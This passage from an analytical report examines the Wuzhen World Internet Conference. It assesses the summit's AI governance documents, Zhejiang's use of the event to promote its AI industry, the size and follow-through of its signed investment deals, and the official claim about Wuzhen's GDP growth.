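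Shanghai's texts have stronger institutions behind them. The state planning agency and other government departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation in eight areas, including data and computing power (Xinhua, *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development*, 2026). The industry ministry guided a second plan, on ethics (Xinhua, *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, 2026). The foreign ministry had published the previous year's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). These bodies have staff and budgets and can carry out the Chinese part of a plan themselves. The WIC cannot instruct any of them. China also made specific offers in Shanghai, including training places for developing countries and the use of its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries.

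Most of the Shanghai documents do not bind other countries either. The ethics plan asks each country to act in line with its own conditions, which leaves a government free to do very little. The founding agreement is different because the states that signed it became members of a body that will outlast the conference. Even so, only 29 states signed. The UN had invited all 193 of its member states to a first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva that same month (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The Wuzhen conference in November came late in a year of many AI meetings.

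### Effects on laws, standards and companies

There is no documented case of a Wuzhen text on AI changing a law, a technical standard or a company's practice. In its review of the 2025 summit, published on a China Daily website, the WIC says that ideas on digital governance are increasingly turning into "mechanisms, cooperation frameworks and policy coordination", but it gives no example of a rule that came about this way.

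The Wuzhen forums are most likely to have an effect through standards, because companies often follow technical standards that no law requires. This work is at an early stage. In May 2026 the AI committee's standards programme held a symposium for more than 30 experts on the opportunities and challenges of writing international standards for responsible AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). At the November summit Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the security study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, hoped that Wuzhen would play a larger part in coordinating standards. Hu Naying, of the government telecoms research institute that contributed to the 2025 safety report, saw the ITU and similar bodies writing the technical norms while Wuzhen brings people together to build consensus. Both comments appear in *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (Gong, Wang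 and colleagues, 2026).

Some speakers at the summit's law forum wanted more than consensus. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, recommended moving from soft law, which relies on voluntary principles, to a combination of soft and binding law. Higgins asked for clear, enforceable rules that are compatible across countries, so that businesses know what is required of them. Guangming Online's *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026) reported these remarks, which were about AI governance in general but also apply to the WIC's own texts.

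The companies that described their safety work in 2026 did not attribute it to Wuzhen. ZTE's chair, Fang Rong, presented building safety checks into every stage of a product's life as the company's own approach. Gao did not connect DeepSeek's limits on open models to any WIC report.

China may influence other countries' AI rules more easily through conversation. A Stanford researcher told Science and Technology Daily that other countries could learn from China's habit of revising its AI rules, and cited the national cybersecurity standards committee's safety framework, which had already been updated three times. An official from Indonesia's communications ministry told the law forum that Indonesia was at an early stage of AI governance and hoped to learn from China and others. If Indonesia later adopts similar rules, it will probably model them on China's domestic rules, which officials can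 read without attending the conference.

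## How Zhejiang uses the summit to promote its industry

The four events that the provincial industry department runs at the summit promote an industry that is already large. According to the department's account of its display at the 2026 expo, Zhejiang's core AI companies took in 683.9 billion yuan in the first three quarters of the year, 27.2% more than a year earlier. In *人工智能，从炫技高手到实干伙伴* (2026), the news outlet Tide News counted 2,112 such companies. Both figures cover only companies above a certain size, and neither source defines a core AI company.

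### The display and the star companies

The Light of Internet Expo is open to companies from anywhere, and Zhejiang has its own section in it. The number of exhibitors in the whole expo has grown slowly, with 601 from 38 countries and regions in 2019 (Dou, *USD10.7 Billion of Deals Emerge From World Internet Conference, Topping Last Year*, 2019) and 670 from 54 in 2025 (China Daily, *Wuzhen Summit draws global spotlight on AI, digital cooperation*, 2025).

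The department fills the Zhejiang section with local products, and in 2026 most of them used AI. Humanoid robots ran a small laboratory by themselves, from measuring out samples to interpreting the results. Robam, a kitchen appliance maker, showed glasses that recognise ingredients and tell the cook when to change the heat. Another company brought an airship designed to stay at 18,000 metres for months.

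The display mainly produces publicity. The department gives technical figures for many exhibits but no orders or visitor numbers for the section. It mentions a battery maker's sale to the oil-services company Schlumberger, but that sale came before the expo.

The open-source pavilion, in the town's internet museum, promoted the province more directly. Its main exhibition presented Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Zhejiang Lab's 021, a model for scientific research, as the "three musketeers" of Zhejiang open source. Alibaba has released more than 460 open Qwen models, with over 4 billion downloads in total, according to Zhejiang Online.

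BrainCo, a Hangzhou company that makes brain-computer interfaces, gave the most convincing demonstration. At the main forum, a man who had lost his right hand in an accident played the piano with the company's nerve-controlled prosthesis. Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker, had its G1 humanoid dance in Wuzhen's old quarter, which drew a crowd but showed little about whether the robot can work. Xiao Yuchen, Unitree's chief scientist, was more informative at the deal-signing conference, reporting that in tests on real robots, a single open model the company released in September carried out 54 tabletop tasks and ten that used the whole body. Zhejiang Online reported that Xiao expected robots to be able to follow instructions in 80% of unfamiliar settings in as little as one to two years.

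The 2025 summit brought together the province's best-known companies in a dialogue for Hangzhou's "Six Little Dragons": DeepSeek, Unitree, BrainCo, the game developer Game Science, the robot maker DEEP Robotics and the design-software company Manycore Tech. China Daily (2025) reported that Ren Xianliang, the WIC's secretary-general, closely linked their growth to an innovation ecosystem fostered by the Wuzhen Summit. The report gives no evidence for this. A China News Service report on Tongxiang, Wuzhen's parent city, gives the simpler explanation that such companies grow up in big cities, which have many universities and skilled people. The association probably helped the summit's reputation more than the companies'.

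### The sub-forum and the contest

The Zhejiang sub-forum brought in senior scientists in 2026. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's institute for AI industry research, described five trends in AI, including the spread of agents in industry. Nigel Slater, a fellow of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, argued that AI would extend what researchers can do but not replace them. The department thinks such debates help companies judge where the technology is going, which may be true but can't be measured.

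The start-up contest's Chinese name means "Direct to Wuzhen", and some English reports call it "Straight to Wuzhen". It has attracted 7,932 entries from 52 countries and regions since 2019, according to *乌镇观察* (2026), the department's review of the week. Winners receive prize money, visits to companies such as Tencent and Xiaomi, and help with finance, recruitment and finding customers. The 2026 contest added a track for one-person companies that rely on AI. The contest is still mainly Chinese, at least in its later rounds. Of the 71 projects that reached the 2025 finals, China Daily counted 11 from overseas.

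More than 40% of the winners from the first seven contests later raised money, nearly 120 billion yuan in all, and five have listed on a stock exchange. These are good results for start-ups, but the judges look for the same qualities as investors, so many of the winners would have raised money anyway. The department's review doesn't compare winners with finalists who narrowly lost, which could test the contest's effect. A few very large companies may also account for much of the money raised.

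Shangyuan Zhixing, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, had already moved to Tongxiang and started mass production when it reached a final of the contest in August 2026. If it does well from here, the contest will have recognised a company that was already good.

### Signing the deals

Parties at the Digital Economy Industry Cooperation Conference signed 116 projects worth over 116.3 billion yuan, the summit's biggest figure and 12% more than in 2025. The conference, held on 4 November 2026, brought together more than 600 people for sessions on AI agents, robots and AI in manufacturing. Seventeen industrial parks took part, and there were seven sessions for pitches and matchmaking.

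Most of the deal-making was finished before participants arrived. On 19 October officials told reporters that they had collected more than 110 projects, which would be worth over 110 billion yuan (China Youth Daily, 2026). By 30 October they had all 116, according to Zhejiang Online's preview. The conference therefore serves mainly as a deadline for deals that local governments and companies have negotiated elsewhere, and as a place to publicise them.

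| Year | Projects | Signed value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | not found | 40.6 billion yuan | Dou |
| 2019 | not found | 75.5 billion yuan | Dou |
| 2020 | 40 | over US$9 billion (about 60 billion yuan) | Synced |
| 2021–22 | not found | not found | |
| 2023 | not found | over 100 billion yuan | Zhou |
| 2024 | not found | over 100 billion yuan | Zhou |
| 2025 | over 100 | about 104 billion yuan, worked back from the 2026 increase | Zhou; Zhejiang Online |
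| 2026 | 116 | over 116.3 billion yuan | 陈 |

Synced's *40 Projects Worth Over USD 9 Billion Signed* (2020) gives the figure for 2020 and calls it a record, although Dou's figure for 2019 was US$10.7 billion. The organisers may have changed what they count, in which case the early years are not strictly comparable. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *从乌镇峰会的一个轮回看举办地的格局和智慧* (2026), a commentary by Zhou Guohui, who has attended almost every summit.

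Signed value is the investment the parties plan, often over several years and phases. After signing, a company usually has to register locally, obtain land and permits, raise money, build, and buy equipment. It can shrink or abandon the project at any of these stages. The department's review of 2026 repeats that signings have passed 100 billion yuan in each of the last three years, but doesn't give how much companies have since spent.

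The 116 projects also vary widely. One is a venture fund, set up by a Jiaxing investment group and a Hangzhou firm, that will look for AI and robot companies to invest in. If one of those companies later signs its own project at Wuzhen, the same money could be counted twice. Another is an agreement between Unitree and China Mobile's research unit in Hangzhou to develop home robots. China Mobile says the unit will design the software and Unitree will make the robots under contract. Both are from Hangzhou, and the China Mobile unit helped to organise the conference. The partnership may be useful, but it brings no new company to Zhejiang.

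A third project is very long-term. Guanglunyun, a computing company, agreed with a Hangzhou district to spend 1.5 billion yuan on the first phase of a network for drones and other low-flying aircraft. This phase covers 139 service stations, while the company plans 4,500 across the province. Guanglunyun had chosen Hangzhou the year before, after its chief executive toured several cities in the region, so it did not come because of the signing.

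### Fuzhou's bigger number

Other Chinese cities hold similar events and publish similar totals. The Fujian Provincial People's Government (2025) reported 455 projects worth 228 billion yuan at the 2025 Digital China Summit in Fuzhou, the capital of neighbouring Fujian. This is more than twice Wuzhen's total for that year.

Promoters of either summit could make it look larger than the other by choosing which projects to count. 林 and 梁 (2025) reported that the 455 projects were all those that Fujian had signed or matched with partners for the summit. The 50 projects at the main signing ceremony were worth 50.5 billion yuan, about half of Wuzhen's total. A year later, Fuzhou signed 22 projects worth 19 billion yuan at its own ceremony (Fuzhou Daily's *Fuzhou Inks 22 Key Digital Economy Projects Worth RMB 19 Billion*, 2026).

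Another Zhejiang event, the Global Digital Trade Expo in Hangzhou, announced 161.98 billion yuan of "intended investment and trade deals" in September 2025, a total that mixes sales with investment (China Daily, 2025). The province now coordinates the expo with the Wuzhen Summit and Alibaba's annual cloud conference, and the three share business contacts, according to *意向采购额突破5亿美元 第五届数贸会向海内外企业发出诚挚邀请* (杨 and 陈, 2026). A company could therefore be counted in more than one event's total, though there is no evidence that any has been.

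### From signature to factory

A typical project from the 2026 list is a plant for vision-guided industrial robots in Zhuji, a city south of Hangzhou. The investor, Xingchen Tansuo, is a Hangzhou company that moved from laser products to robots and specialised AI models in 2019. It plans to spend 1.05 billion yuan, close to the average for the 116 projects.

Xingchen Tansuo chose Zhuji because the city has the world's largest cluster of computerised embroidery-machine makers, with over 100 companies that build the machines or their parts. Xingchen Tansuo attaches cameras to the machines and uses AI to check the embroidery from the first stitch. The factories supply images to train its models and can quickly tell the company when something doesn't work. Xu Haimiao, the company's chair, told Zhejiang Online that being close to the industry helps it understand the process.

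The plant does not exist yet. Two days after the signing, Tide News reported that the company was still doing basic research and development for the project. The plant is supposed to make 60,000 units a year once it is in production, but the report gives no date.

The results of older signings are hard to trace. In 2021 Dongyang, a city in central Zhejiang, signed an agreement for a 5G industrial park with a subsidiary of the technology company Certusnet. An executive predicted output of up to 30,000 sets of equipment a year and sales of 3.6 billion yuan, according to *Jinhua signs projects expected to boost digital economy* (2021). Later accounts of what the park produced are difficult to find.

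Zhou reports that the town of Wuzhen signed 30 projects in 2025 and that most of the investors later registered a local company. Registration shows some commitment, but it costs little. According to Zhejiang Daily, the town signed another 31 projects in the first three quarters of 2026, and two of them were in production by late October. It signed all 31 before that year's summit, so it does not need the conference to sign deals.

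Shangyuan Zhixing is the clearest example of a company that moved to Tongxiang after a recent summit and started production there. It moved its headquarters from Ningbo after the 2023 meeting, tested its production methods in 2024 and began mass-producing driverless vehicles in 2025. Its chief strategy officer, Wang Zhifeng, told Xinhua that the company most valued the chance to test on real roads, which Tongxiang could offer because it belonged to a national pilot scheme for connected vehicles. Ningbo is also in Zhejiang, so the headquarters moved within the province.

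### What factories want from AI

The 2026 conference featured a list of 45 problems that Zhejiang's factories want AI companies to solve. A manufacturing centre in Hangzhou drew it up from a survey of needs across the province. The largest group concerns decisions, such as choosing the best settings for a process or predicting when a machine will fail. Others involve visual inspection, production scheduling and robots that can work alongside people.

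Fu Zheng, the centre's director, said that some of its manufacturing customers worry that a model's "hallucinations", or confident errors, will make production unreliable, and some hope that AI will solve everything, but more are waiting for a successful example to copy. His account is more informative than the department's claim that nearly 40% of the province's larger industrial companies already use AI, since a company can count as a user after one small trial.

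The list is the right approach because it starts with what buyers need. It would also be easy to judge if the centre reported next year how many of the 45 problems had been solved.

### A new Wuzhen every three years?

At the end of the 2026 summit, the organisers said Wuzhen's GDP had grown from below 3 billion yuan before the first summit in 2014 to 11.51 billion in 2025. They described this as equal to building another Wuzhen every three years.

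Taking 3 billion yuan as the starting point and 11 years of growth, the average annual rate is

(11.51 ÷ 3)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 13%.

Guangming Online gives a more exact starting figure of 2.84 billion yuan, which raises the rate to about 13.6%. Neither calculation allows for inflation.

At 13% annual growth, an economy takes between five and six years to double. Most people would take the slogan to mean that Wuzhen's economy doubles every three years, which would need growth of 26% a year and would have made its GDP about 36 billion yuan by 2025, roughly three times the real figure.

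A more generous reading of the slogan is that Wuzhen adds the equivalent of its original economy every three years. Its economy grew by 8.67 billion yuan in 11 years, about three times the original 2.84 billion. That works out to one original economy every 3.6 years, slightly slower than the slogan claims. The figure falls to three years or less only if the original economy is counted as part of the growth.

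Growth has also slowed. Guangming Online put the town's GDP at 10.89 billion yuan in 2024, so it grew by only about 5.7% in 2025. Growth may have recovered since then, as the output of the town's larger industrial companies rose by 52.9% in the first three quarters of 2026. But industrial output includes the cost of materials and can rise much faster than GDP.

| Place | GDP in or just before 2014 | GDP in 2025 | Average annual growth |
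|---|---|---|---|
| Wuzhen | just under 3 billion yuan | 11.51 billion | about 13% |
| Tongxiang | 65.2 billion | over 140 billion | about 7% |
| Zhejiang | about 4.0 trillion | about 9.5 trillion | about 8% |

Wuzhen clearly grew faster than its surroundings. The figures for Tongxiang come from Xinhua and China News Service. Those for the province are estimates, based on the size of its digital economy and the share of GDP that officials said it made up. If Wuzhen had grown only as fast as Tongxiang, its GDP in 2025 would have been a little over 6 billion yuan, about 5 billion less than it actually was. The summit might help explain the difference.

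Tongxiang as a whole, however, grew no faster than Zhejiang. If the summit had boosted the wider area's economy, the city would probably have grown faster than the province. Either the effect was mostly confined to one small town, or something else held back the rest of Tongxiang.

### Did the summit cause the growth?

The strongest evidence for the summit's value is Freetech, which makes driver-assistance systems. Its chair, Zhang Lin, decided to set up the company in Tongxiang after attending the summit in 2016, and he says the visit mattered to that decision. Freetech began with a team of 20 and had revenue of 2.28 billion yuan in 2025.

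Even so, Wuzhen had other advantages. It is within two hours of Shanghai, Hangzhou and Suzhou, and is surrounded by textile and fibre factories that AI companies want as customers and sources of data. Tongxiang built thousands of furnished flats for skilled workers and funded promising research projects. It also has the province's only national supercomputing centre and the road-testing scheme that attracted Shangyuan Zhixing. Because Wuzhen's GDP started at under 3 billion yuan, it needs only a few successful factories to grow quickly.

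Some of these advantages may be due to the summit. The central government has a reason to put a supercomputer or a pilot scheme in a town that it shows to foreign guests every year, and local officials have a reason to spend money there. The summit could therefore have had a large effect even if no deals were signed there. In that case, however, much of the credit would belong to the public investment, which might have done as much for another town.

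A fairer test of the summit's effect would compare Wuzhen with similar canal towns near Shanghai that had no summit. It would also have to account for companies that simply moved to Wuzhen from elsewhere. One robot-parts maker moved its headquarters there from Shanghai less than a year ago, which adds to the town's GDP but not necessarily to China's.

The growth in the number of companies is even harder to interpret. Guangming Online reports that Wuzhen had 12 companies with some connection to the internet just before the first summit and more than 1,200 digital-economy companies by 2024. Almost any business could have had "some connection to the internet" by 2024, and "digital-economy companies" may be a much wider category. China Youth Daily counts 369 digital companies in the town's high-tech park.

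Zhou praises local officials for almost never talking about a payback period. Their patience probably helped, since Freetech took ten years to reach its present size. But the public has paid for the halls, flats and research grants, and it cannot tell from rising GDP whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.
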